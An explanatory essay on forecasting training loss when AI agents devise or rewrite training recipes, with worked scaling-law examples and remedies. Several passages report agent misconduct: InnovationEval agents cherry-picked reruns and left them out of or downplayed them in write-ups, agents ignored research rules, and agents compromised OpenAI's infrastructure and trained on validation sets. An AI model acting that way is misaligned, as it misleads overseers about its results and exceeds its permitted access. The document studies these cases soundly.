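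A forecaster would treat a jump and a steeper slope differently. A jump from a larger model raises all later scores by the same amount, and another may not come until the company enlarges its models again. With a steeper slope, forecasts made from the old trend get further off over time. Too few models have come out since late 2025 to reliably separate the two effects.

### What a forecaster could have known

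In early 2026, an outsider with OpenAI's whole loss history would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02 over the next year. At that pace, OpenAI would have taken more than six years to get from 0.90 to 0.76, but it took about one year. Someone who had followed OpenAI's troubles with pretraining and Brockman's remarks could have expected some acceleration, but gw assembled this evidence after seeing the curve, and it doesn't show how large the fall would be.

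OpenAI was in a better position to forecast, because a scaling ladder trained on the new recipe could have predicted the loss of each large run, as the GPT-4 ladder did. The break in the calendar trend would not have made that prediction worse. But Pachocki published the measured losses and not the forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how accurate OpenAI's forecasts were. A ladder also requires a finished recipe, so before OpenAI had one, its own forecast for late 2026 would also have depended on a guess about how fast research would advance.

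The same uncertainty now applies to the next capabilities, which Pachocki expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to that range at three rates.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Years to reach 0.70 | Years to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

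If the 2026 drop in loss was mostly catching up, the middle row is a reasonable guess and the window is likely to open in 2028. If the new pace lasts, OpenAI will reach the window in the first half of 2027. It may do so sooner, since the unreleased internal model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

Knowing exactly when a model will reach a loss of 0.70 would not be enough to predict what it could do. In a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's account largely supports this. He connected fluent conversation with a loss of 0.99 and new mathematics with 0.76 after OpenAI had built the models. KIberblick reports that he doesn't know which capabilities to expect in the next window and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

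The mathematical results also arrived suddenly. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. A gradual fall in loss can produce this if many problems are slightly too hard for a model and a modest improvement makes them all solvable. The change in loss would give little warning, because nobody knew beforehand how low the loss had to be for a model to solve them.

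Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that there could "conceivably" be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that he doubts alignment and monitoring would advance as fast. He doesn't give a probability. If it happened, the 2026 slope would underestimate the next fall in loss as badly as the earlier slope underestimated the last one. OpenAI could still predict each run from a ladder, but it would have to train a new ladder every time it adopted another advance.

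## Training methods found or rewritten by AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments, already find some of the advances that would require a developer to train a new ladder. Most of these agents search for a better method before the large run begins, so they produce a finished recipe that a developer can test at several sizes like any other. In autumn 2026, two groups instead let an agent change the method while a model was training, which means the recipe wasn't complete until the run ended.

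### Methods found before a run

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. The models propose edits, the scoring program runs each edited version, and a database stores the best ones. The prompts for the next edits include some of these versions.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google DeepMind's main language model. The calculation ran 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. This kind of change hardly affects a forecast because the new code does the same arithmetic in less time, so the loss at a given number of FLOP stays the same. The developer can fit about 1% more FLOP in the same time, which lowers the reducible loss by about 0.1% if the scaling exponent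 is 0.1. Engineers can also time the new code at full size before using it.

A search over architectures can change the loss curve itself. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system that searches for linear attention designs, which, like an LSTM, compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. One agent proposes a design and writes its code, drawing on past experiments and on notes from about 100 papers. A second trains the model and has a helper repair errors, and a third analyses the results. The system scores each design on its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's rating of it, then draws the parents of new designs from the 50 best.

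ASI-Arch tested designs in three stages and compared them with DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention model. The compute figures in the table come from the rule C = 6ND.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per run | Designs trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1 × 10^17 | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 2 × 10^18 | about 150 | 105 beat the existing designs |
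| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 5 | Average gain of 0.6 points |

The best of the five finalists averaged 52.0% on 14 benchmarks, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a newer version of the state-space model Mamba. The weakest finalist beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points and scored below Mamba2. Some of the advantage remained after a thousandfold increase in compute, but it was small. The final test was also about four million times smaller than the largest pretraining runs that Mohri and colleagues cite.

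The study's first version, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, described the system as "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". Critics online suspected that the agents had produced many designs of similar quality and that the winners came out ahead by chance. Others asked whether thousands of rounds of selection had overfitted the designs to the benchmarks, and whether the designs that worked best in small models would also work best in large ones.

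The published numbers partly support the critics. During exploration, each benchmark had only 500 questions, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points on a score near 50%. The five finalists beat the DeltaNet baseline by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. They also processed 18% to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so a DeltaNet model given the same chip time could have trained on more text and closed some of the gap. However, the finalists did beat DeltaNet on the new benchmarks, and design rules taken from the search improved three other families of models by 0.1 to 2.1 points.

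ASI-Arch immediately discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline, because such a low loss usually means that the model has access to the tokens it should be predicting. This safeguard is sensible, but it would also discard a genuine breakthrough of that size, which is the result a forecaster most needs to know about.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran a smaller search with a fairer comparison. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and a shared budget of 80 research rounds. Each round took one proposal through review, coding, training and evaluation. The models they trained had about 150 million parameters, and a design that needed more compute per token was trained on fewer tokens, so every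 run used the same total FLOP. The team's best design beat its baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every test category, and did so again at 1.3 billion parameters with nearly 60 times as much compute.

That is better evidence of transfer, but it comes from one design at two sizes, which is too few to distinguish a constant gain from a slowly growing one. Liu and colleagues also found that when they rewarded the agents only for lower loss, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests. If agents search for whatever lowers the loss, models may be less capable than earlier models with the same loss.

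*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends search by AI agents beyond architecture to preparing training data and designing training algorithms.

### Small-model wins that may not transfer

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible. The model starts from GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents.

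METR sorted the records by how deep an idea each one needed. Shallow and moderate changes, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique, accounted for a factor of roughly 21 in the speed-up. Agents are already good at this kind of work, but many of the gains probably apply only to this contest.

Some records came from faster software. One contributor got a 30% speed-up mainly by switching to a newly released attention library. A frontier developer may already have equivalent code, and faster code doesn't change the loss at a given number of FLOP. Other records came from tuning hyperparameters, such as lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15. Nobody has reason to expect 15 to be the best value for a model a thousand times larger. A third kind of change gives the network information that is hard for a small model to learn. One record added a table about pairs of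 neighbouring tokens, and a large network can probably learn most of that by itself.

Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, is the clearest success. Two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, were later trained with it. A small contest can therefore produce a method that matters for frontier models, but the leaderboard is little help in predicting which method will, because it lists only successes and measures them at one model size.

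The fixed target adds another bias, because a method that learns fast at first but levels off at a high loss can reach 3.28 sooner than one that starts slowly and scales better. Their loss curves cross, as in the comparison between recurrent networks and transformers. An agent rewarded for its leaderboard results would learn to find methods that learn fast at first.

### Methods that change during a run

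An optimizer normally follows rules that a developer writes before training. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) let an agent powered by Claude Opus 5.5 control those rules. The agent monitors the run, diagnoses problems and rewrites the optimizer's source code while training continues. It can write a different update rule for each group of parameters. It learns nothing from earlier runs, so it has to diagnose each one as it happens.

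The researchers designed their tests for someone who can do only one serious training run and has no tuned recipe. They took a 162-million-parameter model from an offshoot of the NanoGPT speedrun and trained it on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or on the usual English text with a quarter of the usual batch size. The language runs used about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP each. They compared the agent with five recipes from the contest's leaderboard, with natural adjustments. The agent matched or beat the best of them in every new setting.

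A second test shows how much of the gain could come from ordinary tuning. Goldfish is a set of small models for 350 languages, all trained with one standard recipe. The table gives the Amharic results in bits per sentence of held-out text, where lower is better.

| Starting recipe | Recipe left unchanged | Agent rewrites the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Standard with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 | 80.73 |

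Trying several learning rates took several runs, and the agent got about 90% of the same improvement in one. When the agent started from the tuned recipe, it gained only another 0.2%. The agent therefore mostly substituted for tuning that nobody had done yet. Frontier developers tune their recipes heavily, so their gains from such an agent should be smaller, unless they have just adopted an architecture that nobody knows how to train.

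The method also helped with image generators. On one, the agent lowered the FID score, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 2.18 with the official recipe to 1.83. Bai and colleagues say that image researchers rarely tune their optimizers, so this baseline, too, may have been easy to beat.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) went further by letting an agent change the training data, objective, update rule and architecture during a single run. The agent reads the network's internal state to find what the network is failing to learn. One tool it devised, which the company calls a phantom gradient, measures where in the network extra help would be most useful. The agent then writes small programs, tests how well they meet that need, and inserts the best one as a new layer. Ordinary training continues around the layer and adjusts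 how much the network relies on it.

The company, which sells AI products, describes its results as early. It tried the method on nanochat, a project for training small chat models, and on CLRS-Text, a set of problems that require carrying out classical algorithms. An ordinary transformer trained on CLRS-Text solved problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding layers during training raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model being modified. Adding a layer that reads the model's hidden states raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%.

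The CLRS-Text result is harder to account for in a forecast. Doubling the training did not close the gap, so the improvement can't be described as a modest compute-equivalent gain. Classical algorithms are also well suited to short, exact programs, and a layer of code would probably help less with ordinary prose. It would likely cause a large jump on a few tasks and little change in the average loss, much as a change of training data can cause a jump in one field.

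doubleAI also compared layers that the agent grew during training with the same layers put in at the start, and found that the timing mattered. The final architecture is therefore not enough to reproduce the result. Someone who wanted to repeat the run would need to know what the agent changed and when.

### What to fit when no recipe stays fixed

A scaling law holds only for runs that follow the same rule, and that rule must be set before the run starts. In a reactive run, the agent writes training code in response to everything that has happened so far, so the update at each step depends on the run's history. A loss spike at step 2,000 of a small run might lead the agent to rewrite the optimizer. The large run might have no spike, or a different one, and end up with different code. A curve fitted to the small runs then combines results from several training methods, and the large run will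 use yet another.

A developer could instead measure the agent and the run together. The "recipe" would be the agent's exact version, instructions, tools, token budget and list of permitted changes. The developer would have this system train models of increasing size, then fit a curve to their final losses. This is mathematically permissible as long as the same process produces every point.

This also adds noise. Suppose a developer lets the agent train three models with 10^21 FLOP each, and they finish at losses of 2.05, 2.08 and 2.11. On the invented ladder used earlier, the old recipe reaches 2.13 with that much compute, and it would need 4.0, 2.3 and 1.4 times as much to match the three models. A 3% difference in loss therefore corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in effective compute. The developer would have to repeat every rung several times and forecast a range for the large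 run, whose single result could fall anywhere in that range.

Forecasts may also be systematically wrong. A longer run gives the agent more time to intervene, so its influence may grow with size in a way that can't be seen in short runs. This would make forecasts too low. The agent has also probably read much more about training small models, including the public speedrun recipes, than about frontier runs, whose methods companies keep secret. It would then do better on the ladder than at full size, which would make forecasts too high. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

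The agent must also stay the same, because replacing it with a newer model changes the recipe even if every other file is identical. Software should enforce the limits on the agent's behaviour, since agents don't always follow instructions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend on exploration and how often to get reviews.

A developer can also let the agent work freely in small runs, record what it does, and turn the record into a fixed recipe. The developer can then train an ordinary ladder of increasingly large models with that recipe, forbid further changes in the large run, and forecast its results with the method used for GPT-4. However, the agent can then no longer respond to problems in the large run, and doubleAI's result on timing suggests that a recorded method may not work as well when replayed at another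 size.

A developer who wants the agent to edit the training method during the large run could test each edit there. Before accepting an edit, the developer would copy the model, train one copy with the edit and one without, and compare their losses after a short stretch. This measures the edit's effect at full size, which a ladder of smaller models can't do. But a short comparison can mislead, since a change such as lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss at once but slows learning later. The developer would also be updating the forecast during training, too late for decisions that have to be made before the run.

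### How much research agents do at leading laboratories

The experiments with agents inside training runs are small, but companies already use agents throughout their research. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organisation for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown.

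These figures measure activity, not discoveries. OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided at 46%, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The high success rate on monitoring is relevant because watching a run and noticing trouble is half of what a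 reactive optimizer does.

An agent with a 46% success rate is more useful when a person supervises it. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, an unaided agent would finish it about 2% of the time. A researcher who catches each failure and tries again could finish it regularly and save a lot of work.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the narrower skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran everyone's code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

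The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert on each problem with 2.3 times less experimental compute on average (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. The models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models seem to be getting much faster at reaching good solutions but only gradually better at finding solutions that people didn't reach. This suggests that training recipes will change more often before the individual changes become larger.

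None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and the most efficient runs mainly combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not have required any. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute and the better filters described earlier improved performance for a given amount of compute, though neither was an exotic invention.

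The tasks were also easier to work on than frontier research because each came with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. Those experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, and an agent that skips this check will report gains that are partly due to chance.

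Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a small forecasting test in the study. They gave models the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, and asked them to predict its score. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, while unavoidable noise alone gives at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of that gap. They may become useful for forecasting the effects of small changes, but predicting a frontier run is much harder than predicting the next experiment on one chip.

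Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives the agent much less to start from. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training technique. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That technique came from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

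GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique achieved no gain. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

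Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) gives the early answer as "No". The evaluation covers one technique in one area, and it compares an agent's single project with a human method good enough to publish, leaving out the human failures. A different group reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors graded the work, and the agents again fell short.

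| Evidence | What the agent starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | A task of two to four hours, chosen by a researcher | 46% completed unaided |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A fixed problem and a fast, reliable score | Matches the best expert with 2.3 times less compute |
| Owen and Bye | A request for a new technique and 3,000 chip-hours | At most 15% of a human technique's gain after correction |

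These results are compatible because the agent gets less help in each successive row. OpenAI's researchers pick the problems, probably ones they expect an agent to manage. TasteVal supplies the problem, the score and a competent programmer. InnovationEval leaves the agent to find an idea, implement it and judge honestly whether it worked. The models also differ, since Epoch AI began its test before Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra came out.

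A forecast can fail long before agents pass the last of these tests, because agents can change a laboratory's training recipe without running the laboratory. They only need to produce many small improvements that a researcher accepts, and the first two rows suggest that they can already do this.

### Three kinds of ignorance

People often worry that nobody will understand a training method devised by an AI system. For a forecast, it matters what exactly nobody understands. The forecaster may not know why a change works, how much it gains at the size of the planned run, or that anyone made it. With Ĝ for the estimated compute-equivalent gain, the forecast from the old curve is:

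predicted loss = E + A·(Ĝ·C)^(−b)

The true loss depends on the real gain, G, instead of the estimate, Ĝ, so the forecast misjudges effective compute by a factor of G/Ĝ. The formula has no term for why the change works. Suppose an agent's new optimizer has a gain of 2 in small tests and 6 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The table applies these gains to the invented ladder.

| What the forecaster knows | Gain used in the forecast | Predicted loss | Error in effective compute |
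|---|---|---|---|
| The gain at full size, but not why the optimizer works | 6 | 1.71 | None |
| The gain in small tests only | 2 | 1.73 | Factor of 3 |
| Nothing, because the change is not on record | 1 | 1.75 | Factor of 6 |

**Not knowing why a change works** does not directly harm a forecast, as the GPT-4 forecast showed. A developer could forecast a model with one of doubleAI's strange layers in the same way if the layer behaved regularly on a ladder of smaller models.

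A forecaster who **doesn't know the gain at scale** will make a wrong forecast, but knows that this information is missing. A careful developer can therefore widen the forecast's range, train more rungs, or prepare for a stronger model than the central estimate suggests.

**A forecaster who doesn't know about a change** loses that protection. They use the old curve and report the old margin of error, which may be very small. Nothing in the calculation gives them a reason to doubt that margin.

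Not knowing why a method works is harmful because it leads to the other two problems. Researchers who know why something works have some idea of when it will stop working. For example, Pearce and Song's explanation of Kaplan's result implied that the distortion would fade in large models. There may be no such explanation for an optimizer that an agent wrote in response to problems in one run. The developer then has only the measured gains, and no measurements beyond the largest model in the ladder.

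Important changes can go unrecorded because an engineer who doesn't know which details matter can't tell them from routine edits. In a list of several hundred edits, the change in numerical precision that greatly improved Khatri and colleagues' results could easily pass for a bug fix. If an agent makes such a change after the developer has trained the ladder of smaller models, the large run follows a different recipe from the one behind the forecast, even though both recipes have the same name.

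Descriptions can also differ from the code. Xu and colleagues had one agent both design and implement each architecture because, when a separate agent writes the code from a description, the result often differs from the design. The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval are a more serious case, since a developer who relied on them would not know how the agents had obtained their scores. Agents may also make changes that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. The company doesn't report that the agents altered a training recipe, but agents with that kind of access could have done so.

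Unrecorded changes can also make a forecast too high. In TasteVal, the most common rule violation was training on the validation set, the text or images reserved for checking progress. If this happened in a ladder, the measured losses would be too low, and the developer would expect too much of the large model. The auditors found no such violations in the newest models' official submissions, partly because the researchers had designed the tasks and instructions to prevent them.

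The remedy that takes the least work is to keep a record. A developer can store the exact code, data and agent version used for each rung of the scaling ladder, compare them automatically with those of the large run, and log every edit that an agent makes during training. The developer can then find changes it would otherwise miss, provided that someone reads the log and can tell which entries call for a new measurement. Agents at OpenAI already put in three times as many workdays as people, so other agents will probably do much of that reading.

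## A worked forecast with an unknown efficiency gain

A forecast can be badly wrong even when every measurement behind it is careful. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP. AI agents chose the recipe, and in tests at 10^22 FLOP it had a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over the developer's old recipe. The developer has prepared its security and safeguards for an effective compute of up to 10^27 FLOP, measured against the old recipe, and wants to stay below that limit. If the gain is still 3 in the full run, the effective compute will be 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well below the limit.

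### How the exponent decides the answer

Nobody has tried the new recipe above 10^22 FLOP, so the forecast extends over a factor of 10,000 in compute, about the same distance as the loss forecast in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. If the two recipes share a floor, the gain changes with compute according to q, the new recipe's scaling exponent divided by the old one's:

gain at 10^26 FLOP = 3 × 10,000^(q − 1)

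The table assumes that the old recipe has an exponent of 0.050.

| q | New recipe's exponent | Gain at 10^26 FLOP | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 1.9 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 1.00 | 0.0500 | 3.0 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 1.10 | 0.0550 | 7.5 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| 1.15 | 0.0575 | 11.9 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The run exceeds the limit if q is above about 1.13, which would raise the exponent from 0.050 to 0.0565. That value is plausible. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer's exponent was 1.39 times that of an LSTM, but only about 1.04 times that of a transformer without later refinements. Ordinary refinements would probably leave the developer below the limit, while a change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers would put it far above.

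### How errors in loss grow

The developer can estimate q by testing both recipes at a second size. Suppose the gain is 1.9 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.0 at 10^22. It has grown by a factor of 1.6 over a hundredfold increase in compute, and the planned run is two more such increases away. Extending the trend gives:

G(10^26) = G(10^22)^3 / G(10^20)^2

With these measurements, the forecast gain is 7.5, which is under the limit. If the smaller test had given 1.6 instead of 1.9, the forecast gain would be 10.5, which is over the limit.

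The two results are hard to tell apart because developers measure loss, and loss barely responds to compute when the exponent is 0.05. A tenfold gain multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of only 11%. A 1% error in the reducible loss becomes a 22% error in compute, since 1.01^20 is about 1.22. The difference between a gain of 1.9 and one of 1.6 changes the reducible loss by about 0.8%. If the reducible part is a fifth of the total, that is less than 0.2% of the loss the developer measures.

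Suppose each of the two measured gains has a standard error of 22%. The formula cubes one and squares the other, so on a log scale the error grows by √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 times, and the forecast is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. One standard error around the developer's best estimate of 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore spans roughly 3.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27. The range would be wider for a larger run because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each power of ten the forecast extrapolates.

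The old recipe is also a source of error, because effective compute depends on how well it would do at sizes up to 10^27 FLOP, where the developer has probably never trained it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how tightly a ladder constrains such a curve. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published ladders by the usual method, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the highest and lowest of these curves.

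Some of that disagreement comes from software that stops before it finds the best fit. On the four ladders, the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better software would not remove the disagreement. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were each within 1% of the best possible fit and still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

These curves are the most extreme the data allow, and they have no probabilities attached. Real forecasts have been much more accurate. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi run was off by 0.2%. *ArchSpace* (2026), a record of research on model architectures, reports that scaling laws fixed in advance predicted the loss of larger runs with an average error of 0.33%. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar result for models of particle collisions. A law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP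 predicted five later runs, the largest with 113 times as much compute, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum error of no more than 0.66%.

All of these forecasts kept to one recipe, and they still aren't accurate enough for the invented case. If the reducible loss is a fifth of the total, an error of 0.2% in the total loss corresponds to an error of 22% in compute, and 0.33% corresponds to 39%. If the forecast were 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, an underestimate of 39% would put the run over the limit.

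The fitting method also strongly affects the forecast's accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods for predicting the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs from only the smaller runs. On average, the plain Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149, Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018, and a neural network that corrected the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.009. The neural network's error was 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP but 0.032 at 10^23. A developer who must choose a method before the large run can't know which will do best.

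An error in predicted loss can grow again when the developer converts the loss into a test score. The largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve relating loss to GSM8K accuracy, so a small error in predicted loss became a large error in predicted accuracy, as van Adrichem and colleagues point out.

### The best of a thousand useless changes

The forecast so far assumes that the measured gain of 3 is noisy but unbiased. If the agents found the recipe by trying many changes and keeping the best, the measurement is probably biased too.

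Suppose agents test 1,000 changes that do nothing. Each has a true gain of 1, but each measured gain has a random error of about 10%. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best change therefore appears to have a gain of e^(0.10 × 3.24), or about 1.4.

Running a thousand trials is now practical. In *GitSwarm* (2026), 20 agents sharing 16 chips completed 1,465 successful five-minute training runs in 24 hours of active time, and lowered the loss of a small language model by 8.8%. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a drop that large, but the luckiest of so many runs will still look better than it is.

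The assumed noise may also be too low. At an exponent of 0.05, measuring a gain to within 10% requires measuring the reducible loss to within about 0.5%. If the error is 1% of the reducible loss, the noise in the gain is 22% and the best of 1,000 useless changes appears to have a gain of 1.9. The bias can also accumulate. If the developer repeats the search three times with 10% noise, measures a new baseline each time and multiplies the three winning gains, useless changes appear to give a total gain of about 2.6, nearly the gain in the worked case.

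Some changes do help, of course. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this situation. The share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is:

s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the true effects and e is the noise in measuring each one. If both are 10%, the change that measures best out of 1,000 has a measured gain of about 1.6x but a true gain of about 1.26x, so half of the measured gain, on a log scale, is measurement noise.

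The figure of 1.4 also assumes that the errors are independent. Agents often try small variations on one idea, and these tend to share their errors, so a lucky outlier is less likely. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias directly in automated searches for good classifiers. At the largest search budget, choosing the winner by its test score inflated accuracy by 0.27 percentage points. A simple formula like the one above gave an upper bound of 1.30 points, about five times as much.

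The developer can remove the bias by rerunning the winning recipe and the old one with new random seeds and comparing them on held-out text that the search did not use. The errors in these runs did not affect which change won, so a useless change again has an expected gain of 1.0. This test takes a few runs, compared with the thousand in the search. One fresh comparison still has 10% noise, and averaging four reduces that to 5%.

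Hu and Tang saw both effects when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. With 16 test questions, reused in every round, the final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

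A test stays fresh only if the developer doesn't use it to choose among the finalists. If the developer tests ten finalists with no real gain and reports the best result, the apparent gain is about 1.17.

Some research agents already include a check of this kind. The spacecraft-control agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns its top few candidates on new seeds and credits an improvement only if it is at least twice the noise. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that uses less compute. The rule accepts improvements of more than twice the noise without a rerun and reruns only smaller ones. This is reasonable with few candidates, but if 1,000 useless changes were compared with an exactly known score, about 23 would exceed it by more than twice the noise by chance on their first run.

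Rerunning an unfair comparison with new random seeds doesn't correct it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined optimizers claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard choice. They argue that unequal tuning and limited evaluation had made fair comparison difficult. If agents run a thousand trials to tune the new recipe and none to tune the old one, every rerun will give the new recipe the same advantage.

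Selection bias makes the forecast too high, which is the cautious direction for a safety limit. The danger is that a developer that has seen the gains from many winning changes disappear may start to discount every reported gain, including the rare one that grows with scale. A fresh test gives the developer a reason to believe the gains that survive, although a test at 10^22 FLOP still provides no information about q.

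### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost | If the recipe changes during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ladder for the final recipe | Growth or decline of the gain with size | About 1% of the compute, plus time | Fails as a forecast of one recipe |
| Withheld largest rung | A wrong formula or floor that nobody has noticed | A less precise fit until the rung goes back in | Tests the agent's past behaviour only |
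| Hyperparameter transfer | Bad settings at full size | Little compute, but needs a suitable rule | Fails |
| Frozen recipe | Differences between the ladder and the large run | Improvements found in the meantime | Impossible by definition |
| Checkpoint tests with preset stopping points | Any error that shows up in the model | Extra compute, delay and a late warning | Works |
| Wider safety margin | None, but limits the harm from all of them | A smaller run or stronger safeguards | Works, but the right size is hard to calculate |

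**A new ladder** most directly addresses the unknown exponent. Suppose the developer adds a test at 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of the planned run. If it measures the gain at 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP with the same 22% error as before, the uncertainty in the forecast falls from a factor of two to a factor of 1.4. Training fewer ladder models to save compute is risky, since Bhagia and colleagues found that their predictions tended to get worse when they did so.

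Tuning requires additional runs, mostly at small sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and saw an accurate one only when they tried 256. Small runs take little compute, since 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model use only as much as one run of a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger models are also less sensitive to their settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The developer can therefore try many settings on the smallest models in the ladder and fewer on the largest.

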